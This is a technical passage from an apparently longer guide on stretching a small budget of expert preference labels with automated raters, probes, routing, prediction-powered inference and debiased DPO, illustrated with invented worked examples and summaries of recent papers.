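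The boundaries also depend on how much the model already knows. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 were enough to bring out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels, the fewest that the company's fine-tuning service accepts. Ten examples are too few to teach law or chemistry, so they probably just showed the model what kind of answer to give, although Mallen and Belrose note that OpenAI's service or the model's earlier training may have made this test unusually easy.

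An expert team can roughly check whether the policy already has the relevant knowledge by testing the policy itself on the pairs with planted errors. If it picks the correct dose in 28 of 30 pairs, a few hundred judgments may be enough to train it to use that knowledge. If it picks the correct dose in only 16, it lacks the knowledge, and the team can't rely on the figures for GPT-4o-mini.

The example's 400 judgments would fall in or near the mixed range, but the comparison is loose. The example's experts are right 82% of the time, so by the earlier calculation their 400 judgments are worth fewer than 170 error-free labels. The experiment also tested classification, which requires a model to recognize a right answer but not to write one. And the budgets in the table leave out the 8,000 correct answers used to train the small model that produced the weak labels. At a dollar each, those answers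 would have cost nearly twice the largest budget.

Automated labels are also much cheaper than expert verdicts. If an automated label costs five cents (an invented figure), 10,000 of them cost as much as eight expert verdicts. At that price, the team can afford as many as it likes, and the automated rater's errors limit their use.

### Spreading a few labels over many pairs

A more recent experiment ran a similar budget test on preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used 500 labelled comparisons to label up to 50,000 others, without asking a language model for its opinion. Their method relies on activations, the internal numbers that a language model computes as it processes text:

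1. Run each labelled answer through the model and record the activations at its last token, in the three layers just past the middle.
2. Fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers that separates chosen answers from rejected ones.
3. Score both answers in every unlabelled pair with the probe, and treat the higher-scoring one as preferred.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO or a similar method.

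Fitting the probe takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. The researchers then compared the resulting policy with one trained directly on original labels from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chat answers. An automated judge picked the better answer for each of 500 prompts. The table shows the probe-based policy's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points. The probe always used 500 labels, while the number used for the other policy varied.

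| Model | 500 original labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so with equal budgets the probe clearly helped two of the five models and made no clear difference to the others. Direct training on 2,500 original labels was better for every model.

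The probe matched between 57% and 62% of the original labels. A perfect probe would match about 75%. Annotators of this dataset agree with each other only about 63% of the time, which means, by the formula from the discussion of expert reliability, that each is right about 75% of the time. A probe that matches 60% of their labels is right about 70% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif regard the probe's result as close to the ceiling because they compare it with the 63% agreement rate.

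If such a probe's errors were random, 50,000 of its labels would be about as useful as 30,000 original ones. In the experiment, they were only as useful as between 500 and 2,500. DPO is sensitive to wrong labels, which may account for part of the shortfall. But all 50,000 labels also derive from the same 500 judgments, so the probe repeated the same mistakes across many labels.

The paper recommends IPO over DPO for labels of this kind, because IPO policies trained on probe labels often matched or beat those trained on 50,000 original labels. Its other results cast doubt on that advice. In all ten comparisons on two further datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO policies trained on probe labels lost more often than they won against those trained on random labels. This pattern looks more like a problem with the IPO training than tolerance for wrong labels.

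For an expert team, the probe is mainly worth trying when no automated rater passes its tests. On Nectar, a 14-billion-parameter model used as a judge matched 90% of the labels, compared with about 75% for a probe on a small model, but on HH-RLHF no judge did better than chance. The team should fit the probe to the base model, before any preference training. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, the average activations for chosen and rejected answers differed clearly in the base model but much less after preference training. The same could happen with preferences from experts whose standards differ from the general public's.

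### When cheap labels reduce the need for expert ones

A few expert labels can easily correct some errors in cheap labels, but other errors can't be corrected at all. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, state conditions under which cheap labels provably reduce the number of expert labels needed. They call the cheap rater a proxy and use a student doctor as their example.

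Two patients of similar age and lifestyle both have headaches in the morning. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers. An experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of something serious and orders a blood test. The student's advice is wrong, but the student has recognized that the two patients belong together and that a third, with fever and back pain, does not. In words, the conditions are:

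- The proxy and the expert group cases in the same way. Two patients get the same advice from the student exactly when they get the same advice from the expert.
- The proxy's range of answers includes all of the expert's. The student does sometimes order blood tests, just not for these patients.
- The answers vary in a limited number of ways, so a short list of numbers can describe them.
- Cases that the proxy treats similarly don't get wildly different answers from the expert.

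If these conditions hold, training can take place in two stages. Plentiful student labels teach the model how to group cases and what medical advice looks like. The team then freezes those parts and uses the expert labels to fit a small adapter between them, which learns that patients in the headache group need a test instead of painkillers. The number of expert labels that guarantees a given error $\varepsilon$ grows roughly like

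$$\left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $D$ is the number of dimensions the adapter works in. Without the proxy, $D$ is the much larger number of dimensions needed to describe the prompts themselves. If $C/\varepsilon$ is 10, reducing $D$ from 6 to 2 lowers the figure from a million to a hundred.

Crowd workers without medical training don't meet these conditions. If they treat a morning headache like any other headache, their labels put patients who need a test in the same group as patients who need painkillers. An adapter whose only input is the group then has to give all of them the same advice. Expert labels can change that advice for the whole group, but they can't separate the patients again.

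The proof assumes that the first stage has learned the proxy perfectly. It also compares only sufficient numbers of labels, so a team without a proxy might need fewer than a million. In slides for the 2025 conference version, Zhu and colleagues give an artificial case that meets the conditions. The proxy ranks answers exactly as the expert does but with less confidence, a regular pattern of error that few real raters will show. Where the expert finds one answer nine times as likely as another, the proxy finds it only 1.6 times as likely.

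Still, the grouping condition suggests a practical test. An expert changes one fact in a prompt that should reverse the preference, such as adding that the patient has kidney disease, and the team checks whether the cheap rater's verdict changes too. Editing 20 prompts at five minutes each takes as much expert time as seven judgments. If the rater is always too cautious but still responds to the kidney disease, a few expert verdicts can correct its bias. If its verdicts stay the same when kidney disease is added, more of its labels won't help with kidney patients.

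The same test works for human raters, and it matters more for them because their labels are expensive. Suppose a junior doctor charges a tenth of an expert's fee and is right 70% of the time. The price of 40 expert labels would then buy 400 junior ones. If everyone's errors are random, the junior labels are worth 64 error-free labels and the expert labels are worth 16. But if the juniors all overlook kidney disease, their labels would train the model to overlook it too.

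### Routing each comparison to the right rater

Since a cheap rater can be good at some comparisons and useless at others, a team doesn't have to choose one division for all of them. Routing decides case by case. The router has to predict whether an expert's verdict would improve the trained model more than the automated label would, which depends on how much more often the expert is right and how much harm a wrong label would do:

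$$\text{gain} = h \times (p_{\text{expert}} - p_{\text{auto}})$$

This differs from sending experts whatever the automated rater is unsure about. Suppose the rater is very unsure which of two reassuring paragraphs reads better and has a 52% chance of being right, while experts have a 55% chance. On a question about two interacting drugs, the rater may be confident but right only half the time, while experts are right 88% of the time. A router based on uncertainty would send the experts the paragraphs, even though experts would improve accuracy far more on the drug question. Comparisons that nobody judges well can be left out, because new ones cost almost nothing.

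One way to learn the gains is to train many reward models, each with human labels on a different part of the data and automated labels on the rest, and record how well each performs. A second model then learns to predict performance from the mixture of labels, and the router searches for the mixture with the highest predicted performance. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues built such a router for comparisons between general chat answers. They trained it on MultiPref, a dataset whose comparisons have both human and automated labels. A team with only a few hundred expert labels would struggle to copy this method, because most of the measured differences in performance between mixtures would be noise.

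*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal, which is how often the model's own answers agree. For each maths or physics problem, the model in training writes eight solutions. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the chosen one, and a solution with the rarest answer becomes the rejected one. If fewer than about half of the solutions agree, the pair is a candidate for the oracle, a more reliable and more expensive rater. Most other pairs keep their automatic labels. But a model can give the same wrong answer eight times, so CoAct also sends some of these pairs to the oracle, choosing those whose problems are least like the ones already verified, as measured by the distance between the model's activations. In the last round for Llama-3 8B, between 83% and 87% of the pairs picked this way had wrong labels.

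The oracle judged 300 pairs in each of four rounds. Llama-3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 23.5% to 43.6%. It reached 34.6% when the oracle judged random pairs, without automatic labels. Across two models and three sets of problems, CoAct's final lead over the best competing selection rule ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 points.

In a separate test, adding automatic labels to the oracle's labels raised accuracy by 4.9 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on physics problems and only 0.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The starting model got 95% of the MATH problems wrong, which made it a poor source of labels for them. In the first round on MATH, CoAct did worse than random selection.

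Xu and colleagues also derive how much mixed labels should help. With $N_e$ correct expert labels and $N_a$ automated labels that have an error rate of $\epsilon$, training on the expert labels alone leaves a gap to the best possible policy that is larger by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{N_a(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_e}}$$

With 400 expert labels and 10,000 automated ones that are wrong a quarter of the time, the factor is 2.7. But the formula assumes random errors, and the probe experiment shows that results can fall far short of such a calculation when the errors are repeated.

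The oracle in these experiments was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, so they provide little evidence about human experts. The method also depends on final answers that a program can compare. A program can't compare eight pieces of medical advice this way, but a team could instead count how often several automated raters give the same verdict.

ROVED, a robotics method from Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues' *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), takes a similar approach. A fast model that matches images to text compares clips of a simulated robot arm by how well they fit a written task, and only doubtful pairs go to the oracle. ROVED performed as well as a standard method with 50% to 80% fewer oracle verdicts. When the oracle judged random pairs instead, the results were worse but could still beat the standard method with the same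 number of verdicts, so part of the saving came from the fast model's labels rather than the routing. The fast model also had to keep learning from the oracle. When the researchers left it unchanged, the robot's success rate rose at first and later fell.

### Splitting the 400 training judgments

The example team sends its first 300 comparisons to the experts at random, as planned, and has the automated rater judge the same 300. The team can then see where the two disagree. Suppose the results look like this, where the last column assumes that experts are right 82% of the time on every type of prompt and that their errors are independent of the automated rater's.

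| Type of prompt | Comparisons | Agreement with the expert | Implied accuracy of the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 180 | 74% | 88% |
| Choice of treatment | 60 | 65% | 73% |
| Doses and interactions | 60 | 52% | 53% |

Overall agreement is 68%, but the rater is close to guessing about doses. Sixty comparisons give a margin of error of about 13 points, so the team can't be sure how bad the rater is on doses, but the 22-point gap between doses and everyday advice is unlikely to be chance.

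The earlier plan reserved the last 100 expert judgments for active selection if a rehearsal showed that it helped. Given these results, all 100 should go to prompts about doses and interactions, for a total of 160 expert verdicts on that type. A selection rule can still choose among those prompts. The automated rater labels several thousand comparisons on everyday advice and none on doses. For choice of treatment, an expert first reads the 21 disagreements, which takes about two hours. If the disagreements have nothing in common, the automated labels are usable. If most of them concern elderly patients, the team leaves those patients out of the automated data or uses the expert verdicts to correct the labels statistically.

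If the team mixed all the labels, thousands of automated labels on everyday advice would outweigh the 160 expert verdicts on doses. The team can instead follow Mallen and Belrose's order and train on the automated labels first and the expert labels last.

The team can check this split without using more expert time. It divides the 300 random comparisons into five groups of 60, trains a reward model on four groups plus the automated labels, and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group. The automated labels used in training must not include any prompts from the test group. The team then repeats the procedure without the automated labels and compares the accuracy of the two versions. If they make different predictions on 60 of the 300 comparisons, their accuracy must differ by at least about 5 points for the difference to be clearly more than chance.

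If the automated labels bring no clear gain, the simplest choice is to leave them out. If they lower accuracy on one type of prompt, the team drops them for that type. The team can also vary the number of expert verdicts used in training. If accuracy with automated labels is about the same with 120 expert verdicts as with 240, more training verdicts will probably add little, and 29 of the last 100 would be more useful as third verdicts on the held-out comparisons where the first two experts disagreed. If accuracy is still rising at 240, all 100 should stay in training.

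## Correcting an automated rater's bias with a few expert judgments

A biased automated rater can still be useful, because the team can measure its bias on examples that experts have also judged and then subtract that bias from the rest of the automated labels. Statisticians developed this correction to estimate averages, such as how often experts prefer one model's answers to another's. Researchers have since applied it to training, but there is less evidence that it works there.

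### Why pooling the labels fails

In an invented example, the experts use the 150 judgments of the final check to compare the trained model with the starting model, and they prefer the trained model's answer in 84 of them, or 56%. The automated rater judges 10,000 other pairs from the same two models and prefers the trained model in 64%. Pooling all 10,150 verdicts gives 63.9%, with a margin of error of about 1 point, but that margin covers only sampling noise. If the rater is biased, collecting more automated labels moves the pooled figure further from the experts' figure, because the experts' share of the verdicts shrinks. With only 1,000 automated labels, the pooled figure would have been 63.0%.

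Only expert verdicts can show a team whether correcting a suspected bias, for instance by marking down longer answers, will help or hurt. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports both outcomes. On a set of machine-written summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human quality scores, so correcting for length discarded useful information. On Nectar, where a language model had ranked seven answers to each prompt and also favoured detail, the correction lowered the share of the two best answers that the method found from 0.58 to 0.52. The correction helped on a third dataset, where people did not share the automated rater's preference for longer answers.

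### Prediction-powered inference

The standard correction is called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the example, the automated rater also judges the 150 pairs that the experts judged, and prefers the trained model in 99 of them, or 66%. On these pairs, it favours the trained model by 10 points more than the experts do. Subtracting those 10 points from the 64% on the large set gives a corrected win rate of 54%.

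Let $Y$ be an expert's verdict, 1 for the trained model and 0 for the starting model, and $f$ the automated rater's verdict. With $n$ pairs judged by both and $N$ judged only by the rater, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first average estimates the rater's mean verdict, and the second estimates the difference between the experts' mean verdict and the rater's. When the two are combined, the rater's mean cancels on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the rater is, provided that both sets of pairs are random samples from the same source.

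A bad rater still does damage, because the second average becomes noisy when the two verdicts often differ. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the automated labels count. The same estimate can be written as the experts' average plus an adjustment:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the team ignores the automated rater, and with $\lambda = 1$ it gets the plain correction, $56 + (64 - 66) = 54\%$. The adjustment averages zero, so any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased.

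The best $\lambda$ depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two verdicts. Suppose each rater picks the trained model about half the time and there are many automated labels. Each verdict then has a variance of 0.25, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{0.25}{n}\left(1 + \lambda^2 - 2\lambda\rho\right)$$

This is smallest at $\lambda = \rho$, where it equals $0.25\,(1-\rho^2)/n$. The experts alone would give $0.25/n$, so the correction has the same effect as multiplying the number of expert judgments by

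$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

If we score each verdict as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, the product of two verdicts is +1 when the raters agree and −1 when they don't. For balanced labels, the average product is the correlation $\rho$, which equals twice the agreement rate minus 1.

### What the correction is worth in expert judgments

The table applies this to the 150 judgments of the final check, assuming balanced labels and a practically unlimited number of automated ones.

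| Agreement with the expert | Plain correction ($\lambda = 1$) | Best weight ($\lambda = \rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 110 | 167 |
| 71% | 129 | 182 |
| 80% | 188 | 234 |
| 85% | 250 | 294 |

When the automated rater agrees with the experts less than 75% of the time, the plain correction gives a worse estimate than the expert judgments alone. Giving the automated labels the best weight never does worse than the experts alone, but at 66% agreement, about what GDPval's automated grader reached, it adds the equivalent of only 17 expert judgments. At 80% agreement, it narrows the margin of error from 8.0 points to 6.4. Adding more automated labels soon adds little. At 80% agreement, 1,000 of them make the 150 expert judgments as precise as about 218, and 10,000 make them as precise as about 232.

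*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses the formula to plan how many expert labels to collect. An automated rater whose squared correlation with the experts is $\rho^2$ reduces the number needed by a fraction of roughly $\rho^2$. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 56% from 50%, the team would need about 545 expert judgments. A rater that agrees with the experts 80% of the time would reduce this to about 349, still more than twice what the team has.

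An imbalance between labels inflates agreement and also distorts this calculation. Suppose 10% of answers contain a major error, and the rater catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the sound answers. It agrees with the experts 89% of the time. Under the formula for balanced labels, 150 expert checks would count as 383. But Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the correlation $\rho$ from the rater's two error rates and the share of faulty answers. Here $\rho^2$ is only 0.31, so the 150 checks count as 218.

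Noise in the experts' own verdicts sets another limit. The example's experts are each right about 82% of the time, so even a perfect automated rater would agree with one of them on only 82% of pairs, making $\rho^2$ about 0.42 and the 150 judgments worth about 259. Doubling the sample requires about 85% agreement, which a rater could reach here only by sharing some of the experts' mistakes. In general, the gain from a perfect rater is $1/(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the experts' kappa with each other, so doubling is possible only when experts agree with each other on at least 75% of pairs. (This assumes that their errors are independent.)

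The correction also does not remove the experts' own errors, because it estimates their average verdict rather than the truth. If each expert picks the wrong answer 18% of the time at random, a true win rate of 59% will look like 56%, no matter how many automated labels the team adds.

In practice the team also has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same 150 pairs, and small samples make that estimate unreliable. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They jointly estimate how often the target model fails, how often the rater catches a failure and how often it raises a false alarm. The rater's two rates must stay within 75% credible intervals from the expert-labelled pairs. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. In the best cases it lowered the mean squared error by about 9%, which in the example would be like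 having 15 more judgments. Grouping the pairs by the rater's confidence and fitting each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30% against the strongest competing method. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels.

### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased estimator that uses only the labels has a lower variance than the correction with the best weight. No such estimator can therefore improve on the factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$. A method that also uses the content of the prompts could do better, as the grouping by confidence does.

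They then bound $\rho$ when the model under test is at least as good as its rater. Let $b$ be the model's true score, such as the share of its answers that are correct. If the rater's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than $b$, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. Adding automated labels, however many, then helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels.

A strong model's score is already easy to guess. If 90% of its answers are sound, a rater that calls every answer sound agrees with the experts 90% of the time but adds no information. The value of any other rater with 90% agreement depends on whether it misses faulty answers or wrongly flags sound ones. At best, it only makes the second kind of mistake, and the expert sample is then as informative as one 1.8 times as large. If it makes both kinds equally often, the factor is only about 1.25.

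Whether the limit applies depends on what the team measures. In the final check, $b$ is the trained model's win rate of about 56%. A rater with 80% agreement exceeds that, so the theorem's condition fails and the noise in the expert verdicts becomes the tighter limit. The condition does hold when the team measures whether answers contain a major error, since most answers pass. It also holds for a win rate of 85% with a rater that agrees 80% of the time. Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two on two public benchmarks only when some of the best models of the time rated much weaker ones. Fine-tuning moves a project away from that situation, because the policy improves while the rater stays the same.

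The same paper explains why the correction is still needed when agreement is high. At 80% agreement, the rater's bias can be as large as 20 points in either direction, because its errors may all favour the same side. If the bias differs between two models, uncorrected labels might be certain to rank them correctly only when their true scores are more than 40 points apart. With yes-or-no questions, the ranking can even be reversed. Suppose every model is right wherever the rater is right, and also on some questions the rater gets wrong. Better models then disagree with the rater more often and score lower, because the rater counts each disagreement as an error.

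A bias measured on one model's answers therefore may not hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between models, which it calls more fragile than estimates for a single model. The held-out pairs contain the old policy's answers, so the example team has to measure the bias on the 150 judgments of the final check.

### Debiased DPO

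In training, the quantity to correct is the loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, compute the DPO loss on the automated labels, then subtract an estimate of how much those labels distort it. Let $\ell(z)$ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with verdict $z$, where $z$ comes from an expert and $\hat z$ from the automated rater. Their debiased DPO minimizes

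$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(\hat z_j)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big]$$

The first sum runs over the pairs that only the rater has judged, and the second over those with both verdicts. The square bracket is zero where the expert and the rater agree, so only the pairs on which they differ contribute to the correction. In the invented results for everyday advice, the experts judged 180 pairs and the rater agreed on 74%, so 47 disagreements would have to correct several thousand automated labels. If there were 5,000 automated labels, each disagreement would have about 28 times the weight of one of them.

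The weights $w_i$ are needed when the experts judged answers from a different source than the rater did. For a pair with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, the weight is a density ratio:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{auto}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{expert}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{auto}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{expert}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{auto}}$ is the model that wrote the answers in the automated set, and $\pi_{\text{expert}}$ is the model that wrote those in the expert set. If one answer is twice as likely under the first model as under the second, and the other answer is three times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 6. This weighting is correct on average but can be very unstable for long texts. If each of 300 words in an answer is just 1% more likely under the first model, the whole answer is about 20 times as likely, and two such answers give a weight of nearly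 400. Generating both sets in the same way is safer, because every weight is then 1.

These weights don't account for differences between the prompts sent to the experts and those sent to the automated rater. The example team sends extra dose questions to the experts but not to the automated rater, so it should measure the correction separately for each type of prompt, using only expert verdicts on that type.

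With so few disagreements, the loss has a further weakness. Let $u$ be the policy's margin in favour of the rater's choice, meaning the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. On a pair where the expert chose the other answer, the square bracket simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma(u) + \log\sigma(-u) = -u$$

Subtracting it adds $w\,u/n$ to the loss, which training can lower without limit by pushing $u$ down. In ordinary DPO, the pressure on a pair fades once the policy has learned it. Here it never fades, so a network with billions of weights could keep lowering the loss by memorizing 47 pairs. The theory of Xia and colleagues avoids this by assuming bounded rewards. A small project has to stop training early, when predictions on other expert verdicts stop improving.

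The more general loss in *PPI++* has the weight $\lambda$ that debiased DPO lacks:

$$L_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{auto, many}} - L_{\text{auto, few}}\big)$$

$L_{\text{expert}}$ is the average loss on the expert verdicts, and the other two terms are the average losses on automated labels for the large set and for the expert-judged pairs. The combined loss is debiased DPO when $\lambda = 1$ and the weights are equal, and ordinary DPO on the expert verdicts alone when $\lambda = 0$. Because the plain correction did badly below 75% agreement, a team should choose $\lambda$ rather than assume $\lambda = 1$.

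### What the training experiments tested

Xia and colleagues took preference datasets, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an automated rater, and restored the true labels on a fifth of the pairs. They compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels and with ordinary DPO trained on all the true labels. In a further test, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the automated labels and one with 30 billion supplied the labels treated as true. The table shows win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks, where the results are from the lower of two randomness settings.

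| Task | Mixed labels | Debiased DPO | All labels true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction clearly beats pooling, and on summaries and dialogue it nearly closes the gap to fully clean data. But the first three rows test it on random errors rather than bias. If people prefer an answer with probability $p$, flipping 40% of the labels at random changes this to $0.4 + 0.2p$. The same answer is still preferred, but by a smaller margin, so the flips add noise without adding a bias toward length, style or a mistaken dose. Enough of these labels would reveal the right preferences without any correction.

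The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, which is to train on the clean fifth alone. By the earlier formula $n(2p-1)^2$, a label that is right 60% of the time carries 4% of the information in a clean one. The noisy four fifths of the data are therefore worth about 3% of a full clean dataset, while the clean fifth is worth 20%. Pooling them lets the noisy labels outweigh the clean ones, so the pooled version is easy to beat. At 60% agreement, the plain correction of a win rate is much worse than using the experts alone. Training a policy isn't the same as estimating an average, but without the clean-only baseline we can't tell whether the noisy labels helped debiased DPO at all.

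Labels from a weak model imitate an automated rater's bias better, because such a model makes systematic mistakes. The weak model's labels matched the stronger model's on 62% of pairs. Debiased DPO gained nearly 7 points over pooling in this test, the most relevant result for an expert project. But the stronger model, which has 30 billion parameters, both supplied the "true" labels and graded the final answers, so the test measures how well the policy learned that model's preferences. The "human" labels in the film-review test also came from a language model. That dataset has 25,000 training reviews, a fifth of which would give about 5,000 clean labels, compared with 400 in the example.

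Xia and colleagues also debias IPO, a method that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Their version, DIPO, generates new answers during training, has the automated rater estimate how often these beat the reference policy's answers, and subtracts the rater's estimated bias. In theory, the remaining error depends on the product of two errors, one in the rater's probabilities and one in the estimated distribution of the expert-judged answers, so it stays small if either is small. The drawback is that DIPO needs a density ratio that changes with the policy. As the policy moves away from the answers the experts judged, their judgments become less informative about its current answers, and the researchers have to cap the weights to keep the calculation stable.

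On film reviews, DIPO raised the win rate from 79.9% with mixed labels to 87.4%, while clean labels gave 96.4%. On summaries, it reached 71.7%, less than the 73.1% that an existing offline form of IPO reached without any correction. Adding a separate term to give the human labels more weight improved DIPO in every test, by nearly 6 points on those summaries. This fits the calculation for win rates, in which fully trusting a mediocre rater gives the expert verdicts too little weight.

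### How selection exposes a hidden bias

A rater can look unbiased on a random sample and become biased when the team starts choosing comparisons. Suppose it overrates longer answers by 10 points on everyday questions and underrates them by 10 points on dose questions. If the random sample has equal numbers of both, the errors cancel and the rater seems to have no view on length. If an active selection rule then picks 80% dose questions, the average error is

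$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 10 = -6 \text{ points}$$

and the reward model learns a dislike of long answers that the experts never expressed. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that ordinary calibration doesn't prevent this. A calibrated rater is one whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, but only on the mixture of comparisons used to check it.

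Their remedy is to estimate the experts' preferences and the rater's deviation together, and to choose comparisons that help separate the two. An expert's chance of preferring an answer depends on a weighted sum of feature differences, $\theta^\top X$, as in the discussion of active selection. For the automated rater, they add a second sum:

$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \sigma(\theta^\top X + a^\top W)$$

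$W$ describes features on which the rater may deviate, such as length, and $a$ says how strongly it does. Let $A$ be the information that the verdicts seem to contain about $\theta$, $D$ the information about $a$, and $C$ the overlap between them. After the deviation has been estimated, the information left about the experts' preferences is

$$A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

Suppose there are 100 evenly matched pairs, and in each pair one answer is more complete and the two differ in length by one unit. Each verdict contributes information of 0.25, so $A$ and $D$ are both 25. If the more complete answer is always longer, $C$ is also 25 and the remainder is $25 - 25^2/25 = 0$, because the rater might be rewarding either quality. If the more complete answer is longer in 80 pairs and shorter in 20, $C$ is 15 and the remainder is $25 - 15^2/25 = 16$. If the split is even, $C$ is 0 and all 25 remain. An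 ordinary design counts only $A$, so it would score the three sets equally.

Du and colleagues call their rule Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD). It also gives more weight to the errors that would change the policy's behaviour most. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of people's votes between chat models' answers, using 17 automated raters, 15 budget combinations and 15 random splits of the data. They measured proxy policy regret, the distance between the policy implied by the estimated preferences and the one implied by a reference fitted to a large set of human votes.

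| Method | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Adding automated labels on random pairs | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Counting information without the adjustment | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the same rule without the adjustment, and 18.9% lower than that of D-optimal design. But it predicted actual votes no better than random selection did, to within a tenth of a point. Most of the reduction in regret from 18.25 came from adding automated labels and modelling their bias, rather than from the selection method. The researchers calculated regret from a fitted reward and didn't train a language model.

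NAOD also rations the wrong kind of label for this project. It chooses which comparisons the automated rater judges and takes a separate sample of human votes as given. The example team can have thousands of comparisons judged automatically for a few hundred dollars, so it has little reason to ration them. To learn what the 17 raters' deviations look like, the researchers used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and automated labels, which they didn't count in the budgets of 32 to 512 human votes. In a simulation with 960 current labels of each kind, NAOD did worse than the unadjusted rule when earlier data were scarce, about as well when there were about as many earlier comparisons as current labels, and better when there were twice as many.

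The example team can apply two lessons from this work with less effort. The earlier checks by prompt type and answer length can reveal errors that cancel out in an average, and only the randomly chosen comparisons show the bias on ordinary cases.

### Letting expert verdicts set the weight

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses data to estimate how far to trust automated raters. It first separates a rater's position bias from its preferences. The log-odds that the rater prefers an answer equal the score difference between the two answers, plus a constant when that answer comes first and minus the same constant when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders therefore removes the constant exactly. In the earlier example, where the rater preferred an answer with probability 80% when it came first and 40% when it came second, this gives a corrected preference of 62%. Averaging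 the probabilities would give 60%, because it doesn't fully remove the bias.

The method then looks for what many automated raters have in common, and fits the human verdicts with scores built from that consensus. It minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{auto}}$$

where each term is the average loss on one kind of verdict. When $\lambda$ is zero, only human verdicts count. When it is very large, the automated raters fix the pattern of scores and the human verdicts merely adjust it. To choose between these, the researchers ask how well each setting predicts a human verdict that was left out of the fit. They use an approximation that gives nearly the same answer as leaving out every verdict in turn, without the refitting.

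Cai and colleagues also work out when relying on the automated consensus pays. Suppose a team is ranking 20 models. Human verdicts alone have to determine 19 score differences, whereas the consensus leaves only one number to estimate, which is how strongly people follow it. With $n$ human verdicts, the consensus is the better basis as long as

$$n\,\Delta < \frac{19 - 1}{2} = 9$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss in predictive accuracy per verdict from forcing human preferences into the consensus pattern. With 400 verdicts, $\Delta$ can be up to 0.0225 on the logarithmic scale of the Bradley–Terry loss. With 4,000 it can be only a tenth of that. A rater that is good enough for a team with few expert verdicts may hold back a team with many.

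In tests on Chatbot Arena with 21 automated raters, DIAL ranked 20 chat models well with fewer than the 800 human votes needed for a stable ranking from human votes alone. When automated labels were limited to 2,000, adding human votes improved the adaptive version but hardly improved a version that relied on the consensus throughout. These tests ranked a fixed list of models. DIAL doesn't train a policy, and no experiment has yet shown that the same weighting works for training one.

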